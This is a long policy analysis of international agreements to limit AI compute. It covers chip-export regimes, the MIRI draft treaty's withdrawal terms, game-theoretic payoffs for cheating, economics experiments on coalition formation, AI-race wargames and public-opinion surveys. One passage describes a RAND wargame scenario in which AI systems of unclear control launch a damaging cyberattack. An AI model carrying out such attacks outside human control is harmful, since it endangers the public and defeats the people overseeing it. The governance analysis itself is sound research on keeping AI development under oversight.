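Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would reward states that accept oversight with access to advanced chips. Members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that met the safety standards of a new International AI Agency. The agreement is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts nuclear exports to states that comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Companies would first record who owns each chip, and reports from six of them would be enough to begin. Suppliers would then document every transfer, accept random audits and build security features into the chips. Members would wait until the last phase before refusing to supply states that stayed outside the agreement.

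Belfield believes the supplier states have their own reasons to take part, because once they regulate their own AI companies, they will not want a "compute haven" elsewhere to undercut them. He expects the agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, because of hostility between the US and China, Chinese objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage.

One objection is that withholding chips encourages smuggling and domestic production. Belfield replied in 2024 that existing controls already created the same incentives, that most assessments found little smuggling, and that Chinese self-sufficiency was years or decades away. If, as Bessent says, Chinese buyers now order few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy, the last point has become weaker, and a threat to withhold chips has less force.

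Critics could also call the agreement unfair, as they do the NPT, because it divides states into those that may have a powerful technology and those that may not. Belfield admits that large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. But they, like any other state, could buy chips if they met the standards.

He gives much the same answer to the complaint that the agreement would antagonise China. The 2024 controls cut China off from advanced chips, he argues, while the agreement would offer a way to regain access. But by late 2026 Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 under licence without accepting any inspection. To attract China, membership would now have to offer better chips than the H200, and the United States would have to stop licensing, for trade reasons, chips that the agreement was meant to offer in return for joining.

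The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants a much stricter agreement that halts work towards superintelligence. The plan treats the United States and China as essential founding members and uses rewards and penalties to bring in other states. Members would get supervised access to the coalition's computing clusters, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. States that stayed out would lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and members would ban imports of their AI services. If an outsider still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling the outsider's hardware.

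The MIRI team recognizes that a small outsider could weaken the coalition. Researchers could move there, members could hide projects there, and its companies could undercut those that bear the cost of safety rules. The team therefore proposes to bar members and their citizens from funding, teaching or otherwise helping banned research anywhere, and to pay former AI developers to do safer work so that they would be more expensive for rogue states to hire.

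These measures might well work on a country that depends on trade with both superpowers. They offer much less protection if the doubtful state is itself a superpower, because the coalition would lose about half its economic weight and its target would have nuclear weapons. The MIRI team concedes that states with their own chips may abandon the agreement and race if they are not sure they can stop an outsider.

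Its historical examples are not reassuring either. It cites North Korea, which suffered crippling sanctions after leaving the NPT but built the bomb anyway, and Iran, whose nuclear programme foreign governments have repeatedly sabotaged. The NPT survived North Korea's bomb, but a halt to superintelligence development could not survive a comparable failure if, as the MIRI team believes, a single reckless project could end humanity. The team's best reply is that chips are harder to make than bombs, and that a coalition containing both superpowers would control nearly all the chips.

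Other plans begin with middle powers, states that cannot match the United States or China in AI but have something that both need. Advocates want these states to agree on limits among themselves and then use their exports and markets to press the superpowers to follow. The supply chain makes this somewhat plausible, since four of Belfield's five suppliers are middle powers. American companies could not produce most of their AI chips without Taiwanese factories, and neither superpower could easily expand its most advanced production without Dutch machines.

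Using this leverage against Washington would be very hard. Belfield attributes the suppliers' support for existing controls partly to their alliances with the United States, and Taiwan relies on American help against China. The effect would also vary by product. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips use, but the third large producer, Micron, is American. Dutch machines already installed in American factories would keep running for some time. A minimum-participation clause could protect each supplier from having to defy Washington alone, but it would also let Washington block the plan by winning over one of them.

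## Treaty texts: withdrawal clauses, notice periods and duration

Any compute agreement needs withdrawal terms. Doubtful states are more willing to join if they can easily leave should joining prove a mistake, but easy withdrawal also gives the other members less reason to rely on them. A government will hesitate to close a training programme, or to leave its chips abroad as a deposit, if its partner could withdraw within three months.

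Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, argues that negotiators need withdrawal terms strict enough to keep states from leaving whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. But if the terms are too strict, states may refuse to sign, or sign and then cheat when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

### What collections of treaties show

States leave treaties more often than lawyers used to assume. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one for every 21. From 1975 on, a state withdrew every ten days on average. Yet only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had any withdrawals, so Helfer suspects that a few treaties turned out badly for many of their members. Older treaties were more likely to have had a withdrawal. Of the 265 concluded in 1945–1949, 14 per cent had at least one.

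None of these figures is a good estimate of the chance that a major power will leave a compute agreement. Many withdrawals are routine, as when a state replaces an old labour convention with a revised one. Helfer also left out bilateral treaties, treaties without an exit clause, and threats to leave that were not carried out. Such threats can be effective. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on air travel, obtained the changes it wanted in the liability rules, and cancelled the notice before it took effect. A party that only pretends to have doubts about a compute agreement could do the same. A rule against cancelling a notice would discourage this, but it would also prevent a government that had sincerely changed its mind from staying.

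Some treaties let a party withdraw at any time, while others allow it only after a fixed number of years, at set intervals or on a single occasion. Most do not require a reason, but arms control treaties usually do. They let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and they require it to describe those events. Only the departing state judges whether the events were extraordinary, so the requirement cannot stop it from leaving, though it may embarrass its government.

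The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has studied why these clauses differ. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) links the design of exit clauses to the problem a treaty has to solve, such as enforcing restraint or making a promise credible. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos argues that details such as the length of notice stop states from using flexible terms in ways that would disrupt their cooperation. Her earlier work on duration treats a limited term as insurance for states that are unsure who will gain most from an agreement, because they can sign for a few years and renegotiate once they know more. On that view, a short-term AI treaty need not signal weak commitment.

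This research explains more about how states write treaties than about whether the clauses work. States that trust each other probably choose different terms from states that do not, so when few states leave a treaty with a long notice period, the reason may be their trust in each other rather than the notice period.

Some obligations continue after a party has left. Many bilateral investment treaties have sunset clauses, which protect existing investments for years after the treaty ends. *Strategized Exit* (Wu, 2024) examines 473 such treaties across 112 countries and 50 years. States designed the clauses to lock in countries that import capital, but Wu argues that a long sunset period may instead benefit a host country whose reputation has improved. Such a country can end the treaty while its existing investors keep their protection. A compute agreement could similarly require a departing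 state to accept several more years of inspections of the chips it bought as a member. This would be harder to enforce, because investors can take a government to arbitration, but no tribunal could make a superpower admit inspectors.

### Leaving for a while

A government in a crisis may need relief from a treaty for a year without wanting to leave permanently. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models escape clauses, which let a state suspend its obligations, accept a penalty and return in good standing. Two identical countries first bargain over the penalty and then set their trade barriers in repeated rounds. In any round, an unforeseen shock may increase the pressure on a government to protect its industries. If it suspends its obligations, its partner tolerates this because it may want the same tolerance later.

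If the penalty for using an escape clause is too low, governments use the clause all the time, and if the penalty is too high, they abandon the agreement when a severe shock comes. With Gan's payoffs, racing alone brings 0.7 more than restraint in a single round, so a state would escape every time if the penalty were below 0.7. Rosendorff and Milner also expect escape clauses to make agreements easier to reach, because the parties have less reason to fight over terms they can later adjust.

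Escape clauses suit trade agreements better than compute agreements. A country can remove a temporary tariff, but a state that trains a larger model during a one-year suspension keeps the model. Escape clauses could work for obligations whose suspension brings no lasting advantage, such as a deadline for declaring small data centres. For a limit on training runs, the state using the clause would have to cancel its advantage, perhaps by giving the other side the finished model or the right to a run of the same size. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements on nuclear arms had no escape clauses.

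### The default rules

International law supplies exit terms for treaties that have none. In *Terminating Treaties*, Helfer (2012) counts at least thirteen articles on the subject in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave a treaty under its terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Under Article 56, a party cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, it must give at least 12 months' notice. Article 62 allows exit after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the original circumstances were an essential basis for the parties' consent and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have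 to perform.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper on how an AI treaty might end, suggests that Article 62 could apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. This argument has a serious weakness, because Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating a compute agreement would foresee this one.

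Helfer explains in *Exiting Custom* that a state usually cannot withdraw from only part of a treaty. So a party could not drop the limit on training runs and keep its access to chips unless the text allowed that. Helfer also explains that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before its exit took effect.

The default rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties do less for the states that stay. After a serious violation, Article 60 allows the other states to suspend or end the treaty under certain conditions. A bilateral treaty ends when one side leaves. But if a member of a multilateral treaty leaves lawfully, the rest remain bound to one another, even if fewer remain than the treaty needed to enter into force (Article 55). A minimum-participation clause therefore protects a willing state only until the agreement enters into force, unless the drafters extend it.

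### Whether a president can leave alone

The United States can make an international commitment in several legal forms, which differ in how well they protect a partner if the next president wants to withdraw. Under US law, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, while a congressional-executive agreement needs ordinary majorities in both chambers. A president can make a sole executive agreement without Congress, and the next president can drop it just as easily. Any understanding between Trump and Xi made without Congress has this weakness.

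Senate approval is hard to get, so it shows a partner that support for a treaty extends beyond the president's own party. But the Constitution has rules for making treaties and none for leaving them, so Senate approval does not settle who may end one. Members of Congress sued President Carter when he ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case, *Goldwater v. Carter*, without deciding whether he had the power. Later presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. In December 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but lawyers disagree about whether such a law is constitutional.

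Courts in other countries have been more willing than American courts to limit a government's power to withdraw from treaties. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the government needed Parliament's authority to begin leaving the European Union, and a South African court stopped the government's withdrawal from the International Criminal Court. Those rulings rest on different constitutions, so they are a poor guide to what an American court would do.

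A partner might find a domestic statute more reassuring than the treaty itself. If Congress wrote the compute limit into law, American companies would still be bound by it after a president withdrew from the agreement, unless Congress passed a new act to change it. Congress has passed laws to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone. The protection would be incomplete, because a president could enforce the law weakly, and a law about companies might not cover the government's own projects.

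China's constitution lets the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decide whether to ratify or abrogate treaties, but the Communist Party controls that committee. Ratification therefore gives American negotiators little evidence of whether China would stay in a treaty if its leaders changed their minds.

### Two drafts for AI

Finke's proposal and a draft treaty from the MIRI Technical Governance Team have nearly opposite terms for withdrawal. The draft is in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

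| Term | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First members | NATO states and China | United States and China, then others |
| Limit on training runs | A ceiling, to be raised in steps | A ban above 10^24 operations |
| Duration | Five years, with a possible two more | Unlimited, with a review every three years |
| If members cannot agree on what comes next | The agreement lapses | The agreement continues |
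| Notice of withdrawal | 4 months | 12 months |
| Chips of a departing state | No special rule | Removed from its territory or disabled |

#### Finke's five years

Finke assumes that members cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. He also assumes that some states outside the agreement have a smaller but real ability to develop frontier AI. He focuses on when members should relax the limit. None of the eight international agreements he surveyed contains a test for deciding whether it has achieved its purpose.

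Finke judges possible conditions for raising the limit by four criteria, in order of importance: whether they track the real danger, whether they leave states enough sovereignty, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, and whether they have precedents. A fixed date is easy to check but tracks the danger badly. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness tracks it better, but experts would argue about whether there had been enough. Finke therefore proposes to impose the limit at once and give a new organisation five years to propose the conditions. If the members cannot agree on them, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

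Any member that wants to be free of the agreement can simply reject whatever the organisation proposes and refuse the extension. If renewal required the consent of all 32 NATO members and China, and each were independently 98 per cent likely to agree, it would have only about a 51 per cent chance. One remedy Finke mentions is to let a chosen subset of members decide.

Finke bases his four-month notice period on how fast data centres can be built. He imagines that a state outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a site for them. He wants a member to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed build of a frontier facility took about four, so Finke chose four. This is shorter than in most treaties, at the 28th percentile of the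 86 agreements for which Koremenos and Nau recorded notice periods. Arms control treaties often have even shorter periods, such as the three months required by the NPT (Finke's survey gives six by mistake).

A four-month notice period leaves no margin even on Finke's figures, in which an outsider builds a site in four months. If a member detects the construction after one month and gives notice the same day, it is released from the agreement one month after the site is ready. If the outsider builds in two months, the member is released three months after the site is ready, and if construction takes 12 months, seven months before.

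The notice a member needs depends more on the treaty's compute limit than on how fast an outsider can build. Finke considers a run that needs a gigawatt-scale site. But 1,000 H100-class chips at 40 per cent efficiency could perform 10^24 operations in about 29 days, and an outsider could probably put that many in an existing building. Under a limit as low as the one in the MIRI draft, no practical notice period would protect a member from an outsider that already had the chips. Finke acknowledges that smaller sites would take less time to build, and that his reasoning would change if members could monitor or prevent the outsider's purchases.

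A short notice period helps a member that is worried about an outsider, but it gives the remaining members less time to prepare when the state they fear is the one leaving. He does not discuss this drawback.

#### The MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that some models had already passed by 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24. Under Article IV of the draft, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, but the accompanying notes contradict this by describing the band as requiring "reporting but not approval". States would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-class chips into declared facilities. Sixteen such chips would need about two years to reach the banned level.

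A state could leave only by citing extraordinary events and giving a year's notice. During that year, it would have to help the other members ensure it could not develop dangerous AI after leaving. It would send its large clusters and chipmaking equipment to a place approved by the agreement's Executive Council, or disable them permanently. The other members could still use sabotage or force against it if they had credible evidence it was working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues found no earlier treaty with exit terms this strict. They think barriers to leaving are necessary because one departure could start a general race.

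The obvious objection is that no superpower would agree to give up its chips. When a reader doubted that the terms could ever pass, one of the drafters admitted to having little expertise in withdrawal clauses and little confidence in these, but argued that leaders would consider such a treaty only if they were already alarmed about superintelligence. Members would then be denying chips to outsiders anyway, the drafter reasoned, so staying out or leaving would look unattractive. This argument is less convincing for the United States or China, which would lose more than other states by giving up their chips and could better resist pressure to join or stay.

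The draft is also weakest against those two because they are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which acts by consensus. Either could veto an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory or refuse to approve a destination for its chips, which would leave only the threat of sabotage or force.

Scher and colleagues list options for negotiators who want stronger barriers, including kill switches that let each side shut down the other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several states renew their licences, and sites in third countries. All of these would slow down an honest member whose partner had cheated. Aarne and Petrie see the same danger in restrictions built into chips.

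Strict exit terms may also lead governments to cheat secretly instead of withdrawing openly. With Gan's payoffs, a government that has decided to stop complying gets 1.0 if it leaves openly, 1.0 if it cheats and its partner finds out in time, and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. It should therefore try cheating first, unless being caught brings a further penalty. If monitoring exposes 90 per cent of breakouts in time, a penalty of about 0.24 makes open withdrawal the better choice. If withdrawal lowers the government's payoff by 1 because it has to give up its chips, the penalty must be about 1.4. If monitoring exposes only 32 per cent, the level that just deters a breakout in Gan's example, the required penalties rise to 4.7 and 7.9. These figures are illustrations, not published results, but they support Helfer's warning that onerous exit terms can lead to violations.

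### Matching the terms to the doubt

A fixed term without early exit directly addresses the fear of a change of government. Any five-year term includes at least one American presidential election, and the winner would inherit an obligation with a known end. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty allowed withdrawal, but not before the end of 1936, and Japan's notice ended it on the earliest possible date.

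Renewal dates also create a last round. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, neither side has reason to cooperate in the final round and, expecting that, neither has reason to cooperate in the round before. Finke expects developers who doubt that an agreement will continue to spend its last months preparing to expand. In Gan's model, secret training becomes less attractive as the end approaches, because the follower has too little time left to overtake. Both could happen at once, with developers buying many chips but rarely cheating. Longer terms would mean fewer last rounds and fewer chances for a bluffing party to ask for concessions.

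Review conferences are useful when members sincerely doubt that the rules still fit the technology, or that a weak government can carry them out. They also give an unhappy member a place to complain before it leaves. They cannot expose cheating, and they do not bind a new president. The NPT's members have never amended it but have adapted it at conferences every five years. The MIRI draft sets a three-year interval because AI changes quickly, but in Gan's main example an agreement lasts only 18.9 months. Because reviews are so infrequent, the draft also lets the head of its technical body change the compute thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change holds for 30 days, after which both the United States and China must approve it.

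Graduated limits are more useful when the worry is a partner's hidden intentions. Each side can begin with steps that are easy to reverse and go further only after the other has done the same. Scher and colleagues suggest, for example, that states could declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-class chips in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. A sincere state then risks less at each stage. But an insincere state can also complete the easy stages, so the early steps must include one that it would be reluctant to take, such as admitting inspectors. Finke proposes raising a limit in steps, which carries a different risk because members can lower the limit again but cannot take back what others learned from larger runs.

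Automatic suspension would free the remaining members when a named state left, so that none stayed bound while a rival raced. This would make withdrawal less damaging for them without making it harder for the departing state. Some treaties have a cruder version, such as the Genocide Convention of 1948, which would lapse if withdrawals left it with fewer than sixteen parties. For a compute agreement, the release should take effect on the day the departing state's notice expires. The others could use the notice period to prepare, and Finke's four months would cover the two-month restart delay in one of Gan's examples, provided the departing state kept to the limit until then. The clause should name only states whose departure would defeat the agreement's purpose, because otherwise a minor member's departure could end the agreement for everyone. It should suspend only the limits on training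 and leave declarations and inspections in force, because the remaining members would need to watch one another more closely.

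## Laboratory games, policy exercises and surveys

The models in earlier sections assume that each party does what gives it the highest payoff. Economists test this by paying people, mostly students, to play small versions of treaty negotiations. The players often turn down agreements that would make them better off, usually when somebody else would gain more by staying out. They also cooperate less than the theory allows when their partnership may end at any time.

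### Known and uncertain danger

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave €40 to each student in 30 groups of six. In each of ten rounds, each player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, its members kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing that money, depending on the treatment.

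A player who pays an equal share of a successful group's total keeps €20. A player who pays nothing in a group that fails can expect to keep €4 if the risk is 90 per cent, €20 if it is 50 per cent and €36 if it is 10 per cent. Five of the ten groups facing the 90 per cent risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent. The other five groups at 90 per cent mostly missed the target by a small margin, even though every player knew that success was worth five times as much as failure.

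Those players knew how much they needed to contribute. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of ten contribute poker chips to avoid a loss. Most groups succeeded when they knew that 150 chips would be enough. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, the groups failed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

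A simplified example shows why uncertainty about the threshold matters. Suppose that each of ten players loses €15 if the group misses the threshold, and that withholding one chip saves its owner €1. If the group has exactly enough chips and everyone knows it, a player who withholds one saves €1 and loses €15. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range 100 chips wide, and the group has already reached the bottom of that range. Withholding a chip then raises the risk of the loss by only one percentage point, which costs its owner 15 cents on average. The player still gains by withholding it, even though the ten players together lose an average of €1.50. Contributing the chip would be better for the player only if the range were less than 15 chips wide.

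A known threshold therefore creates an assurance game, and a very uncertain one creates a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes nature as the enforcer when the threshold is known, because any party that cheats brings the catastrophe on itself. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* tested for a dividing line like the 15 chips in the example, and found that behaviour changed sharply around the line their theory predicted.

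In similar games, players did worst when they did not even know the probabilities, although early offers to pay a fair share helped. Groups with a known threshold largely contributed what they had pledged, but groups with an uncertain threshold pledged less than they had proposed and then contributed less than they had pledged. Groups still cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

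The danger threshold for AI training is much less certain than the thresholds in these games. The highest proposed limit is a thousand times the lowest, and better algorithms keep moving the danger point. Experts also disagree about whether there is a threshold at all, whereas the players in the laboratory all had the same information. Even if a treaty sets an exact limit, the danger point remains uncertain, so a government that trained a model slightly above the limit would have good reason to think that nothing terrible would follow.

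Setting the limit far below any plausible danger makes this problem worse, because small violations are then almost certainly harmless. A cautious limit may still be right, but the parties would have to enforce it through monitoring and penalties, because fear of the immediate consequences would not prevent violations. Research that narrowed the range would help only if it narrowed it greatly. In the example, cutting the range from 100 chips to 50 would still leave each player better off withholding.

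### Refusing to go ahead without everyone

Coalition theory predicts that a few willing states will go ahead while the others free-ride. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) tested this with 164 people at the University of Amsterdam, who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player had 20 points per round, and every point contributed to the common project gave each of the four players 0.4 points in one treatment and 0.65 in another. In about half the groups, players could first volunteer for an organisation whose members had to contribute everything. The organisation cost two points to run, and it formed only if all the volunteers approved it after learning how many had volunteered.

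At the lower return, three members are enough to make the organisation worthwhile. Each member ends the round with 23.3 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributes, while the player who stays out gets 44. Yet when exactly three players volunteered, they formed the organisation only 23 per cent of the time. When all four volunteered, they formed it 69 per cent of the time over the whole experiment and 94 per cent in the last five rounds. A volunteer who voted against a three-member organisation gave up about three points to stop the fourth player from gaining 24.

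Kosfeld and colleagues explain this as a dislike of unequal outcomes, but it could also be strategic. Because the same four people stayed together for 20 rounds, a volunteer could reject a partial organisation to push the fourth player into joining next time. The experiment cannot fully separate the two motives, but governments could have either.

The chance to form an organisation raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points at the lower return. At the higher return, the gain was small and not statistically significant, and players whose attempt to form an organisation had failed contributed 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option. This difference is weak evidence (*p* = 0.07) that a failed negotiation can leave the parties less cooperative than if they had never tried.

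In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) let players set a minimum-participation clause. They put 72 people into groups of six for 20 rounds. In each round, the group voted on how many members an agreement would need, and each player then decided whether to join while watching the others' decisions on screen. Members each contributed 10 points to the project, and each contribution brought every player 4.5 points on average. All six contributions had value in half the groups, but only the first three did in the other half.

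| | All six contributions count | Only three count |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which an agreement formed | 85% | 47.5% |
| Success rate when the group had chosen the most efficient minimum | 95% | 47.5% |
| Group earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

When only three contributions counted and the group had voted for a minimum of three, the agreement failed in 31 of 59 rounds. In 18 of these, the player who blocked it had voted for that minimum. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that such players hoped others would form the coalition, but preferred no agreement to contributing themselves. Some groups prevented free riding by requiring all six players to join, even though this wasted half their contributions. The published version of the experiment, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, also concludes that players often deliberately block profitable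 coalitions.

These percentages come from only 12 groups, with one session for each of four treatments, so they are much less precise than percentages from 240 independent rounds would be. They point in the same direction as the Amsterdam results, which counts against plans in which suppliers or middle powers limit their own AI development first. Such plans might benefit every member and still fail because voters or ministers resent holding back while China or the United States does not. A clause that requires every indispensable state to join avoids this objection, and it worked very well in the laboratory.

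In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that few players joined coalitions that demanded full cooperation, and that lowering the demand did not attract more. Cooperation improved when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound them all. Under this rule, a compute regime would start from the least strict limit proposed by any founder.

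In other negotiation experiments, a uniform commitment worked better than separate national pledges or targets fitted to each party, especially when someone enforced it. Reviewing pledges in public raised contributions only slightly. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (2024) reports no reduction in emissions from such agreements. A single ceiling on training runs would be closest to a uniform commitment, but it is also the arrangement that a country with more chips has most reason to resist.

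### When a partner may leave

In both experiments on forming institutions, the computer automatically collected the promised contribution from every member, so players could doubt only whether others would join, not whether members would comply or stay. Without this enforcement, a player could join just to meet the minimum membership and then cheat, as an insincere state might.

The experiments closest to the earlier calculations about staying and leaving use partnerships that may end at random. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Pedro Dal Bó (2005) had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma. In some games, a die roll after each round decided whether the pair would continue. Players cooperated about 9 per cent of the time when the game always ended after one round, 27 per cent when it had an even chance of continuing, and 38 per cent when the chance was three in four. They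 cooperated less when they knew exactly how many rounds they would play than when the game had the same expected length but an uncertain end. This supports the worry about treaties that expire on a fixed date.

Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette (2011) found in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that experienced players do not reliably cooperate just because cooperation is an equilibrium. A stricter test is whether cooperating is still the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is only 50% likely to cooperate at all. With Gan's payoffs and a partner who announces any departure, this test raises the required chance of staying from 0.35 to 0.47 per round. Even passing this test did not guarantee cooperation in the laboratory. The thresholds calculated earlier are therefore best treated as minimums, below which an agreement should fail and above which it may still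 fail.

In these games chance ended the partnership for both players at once. Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017) instead let either partner leave a joint project for a private one without forcing the other out. Each player saw whether the other had left, but not how much effort the other had put in. The joint project could fail through bad luck or because the partner had not tried, so a player had to guess the cause before deciding whether to stay.

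Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2015), in *Of the stability of partnerships when individuals have outside options*, found that players left their partnerships too often, and attributed this to players overestimating how likely their partner was to leave. Pairs were therefore better off overall when leaving was harder. A government could make the same mistake if it read an ambiguous inspection report, or a hostile speech by an opposition candidate in the partner country, as a sign that the partner was about to leave the agreement.

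The volunteers in Amsterdam judged one another much more accurately. In the lower-return treatment, they estimated on average a 65 per cent chance that all four players would volunteer, and 63 per cent of them were in a group where all four did (calculated from the published counts). They had the same partners for 20 rounds and saw the number of volunteers each round, whereas Gaudeul's players saw only a noisy result of their partner's effort. This fits the case for frequent, low-stakes exchanges such as data-centre declarations, which give each side a record of the other's behaviour before anything important depends on it.

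The right to leave can also be useful. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, compared two ways voluntary participation might increase cooperation in a one-off game. People could either choose whom to work with at the start or threaten to leave a partner who did not contribute. Only the threat of exit had a clear benefit. Gaudeul and colleagues' results do not necessarily contradict this. A threat to leave discourages free-riding if the other player can recognise it. If bad luck looks the same as cheating, an honest partner may be abandoned too. So the better the monitoring in a compute agreement, the safer it is to let parties leave quickly in response to a violation.

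The order of decisions also matters. In *Not It*, McEvoy studied players who decided in turn whether to opt out of a coalition that did not need everybody. Each player has reason to opt out early, because those who remain must then join or lose the agreement. A state that delays ratifying a treaty risks facing that choice, though it also gains the bargaining power of a last member.

Very few experiments give one player more weight than the rest. *Climate Agreements with Asymmetric Countries* (2019) compared large and small countries, and found that the typical large player emitted less than predicted for a self-interested player, while the typical small one emitted roughly the predicted amount. This is mildly encouraging if the party whose commitment is in doubt is a superpower. But the large players in that game had no rival threatening to overtake them, and emitting less did not endanger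 their security.

None of these experiments tests the case that matters most for compute, in which one irreplaceable player has private reasons to stay or leave and can leave after the others have given something up. An experimenter could test this without much difficulty by giving one member of McEvoy's six-person groups a randomly drawn payoff for leaving, hidden from the others, and varying whether the group gets one round's notice before that member leaves.

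### From students to governments

The experiments show the effect of changing one rule while the rest stay the same, such as requiring only three players instead of six. Treaty records cannot isolate the effect of a single clause in this way. However, the 95 per cent success rate for unanimous agreements among students does not indicate how often governments would succeed. Kosfeld's players earned an average of €23.90 for two hours, and students in a laboratory do not answer to a legislature, an army or an electorate, or risk losing a war.

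The available evidence suggests that experienced officials are less willing than students to accept unfair offers. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (2014), LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues tested 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years of experience in diplomacy or strategy. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The leaders rejected low offers more often than students or the general public did, and the more experienced leaders made higher demands.

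Students are probably not the only people who refuse profitable but unequal deals. Elections may also favour tougher negotiators. When players in one version of the collective-risk game elected representatives, they tended to choose selfish ones, who contributed little and left fairer players to make up the difference.

*The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, a review of experiments in which groups could choose their own rules, finds that many players fail to set up an institution and then do badly. Among the main barriers it identifies are the cost of institutions, any remaining incentive to free-ride, and too little opportunity to learn. A compute agreement would face all three. Governments have more time to learn than players in a single session, but they might not get a second attempt after a successful breakout.

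### Acting out an AI race

Policy exercises replace the simple payoffs of a laboratory game with a detailed story. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and leading AI companies, mainly American and Chinese, and decide over several simulated years what to research, whom to regulate and whether to make deals. Facilitators determine the outcomes. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years.

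Players repeatedly made international agreements, which often came under strain. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that began with strong reasons to compete. Weak cybersecurity was another recurring theme, since a team that could steal a rival's work had less need to do its own. Theft could also undermine a real compute limit, because a state that stole a finished model would gain its capabilities without a prohibited training run.

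These observations can help identify ways an agreement might break that its drafters have overlooked, but they are poor evidence of how often it would break. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report patterns that facilitators remember, without a control group. The designers also decided that transformative AI was possible within the game, that racing made it more dangerous, and that teams could talk to each other. If cooperation is the main way to avoid disaster under those rules, its importance in the results comes partly from the rules themselves. If other designers made an early lead safe and decisive, the same players would probably race.

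RAND's exercises test crisis decisions more than treaty-making. In *Infinite Potential*, a series begun in 2025, participants play senior American national security officials. In one scenario, Robot Insurgency, AI systems carry out a damaging cyberattack, and it is unclear who controls them. Whether the players favoured retaliation or cooperation with other states depended heavily on whom they held responsible. Officials would face the same difficulty under a compute agreement if a monitoring report were ambiguous. They might have to decide within weeks whether a rival government, a company or nobody had meant to break the limit.

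All the players in such an exercise are on the American side, so it cannot show whether Beijing would accept an offer or believe an explanation. When a team does play China, Western participants usually decide what its motives are. An exercise would be more informative about uncertain commitment if officials from both countries played several versions of the same scenario that differed only in the partner's domestic politics.

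### Public support before and after a defection

Surveys show wide support for controlling AI, though the results depend on the exact question. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for that position, but Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants America to stay ahead in AI, found similar caution. Their *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) reported that 80 per cent of Americans preferred to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

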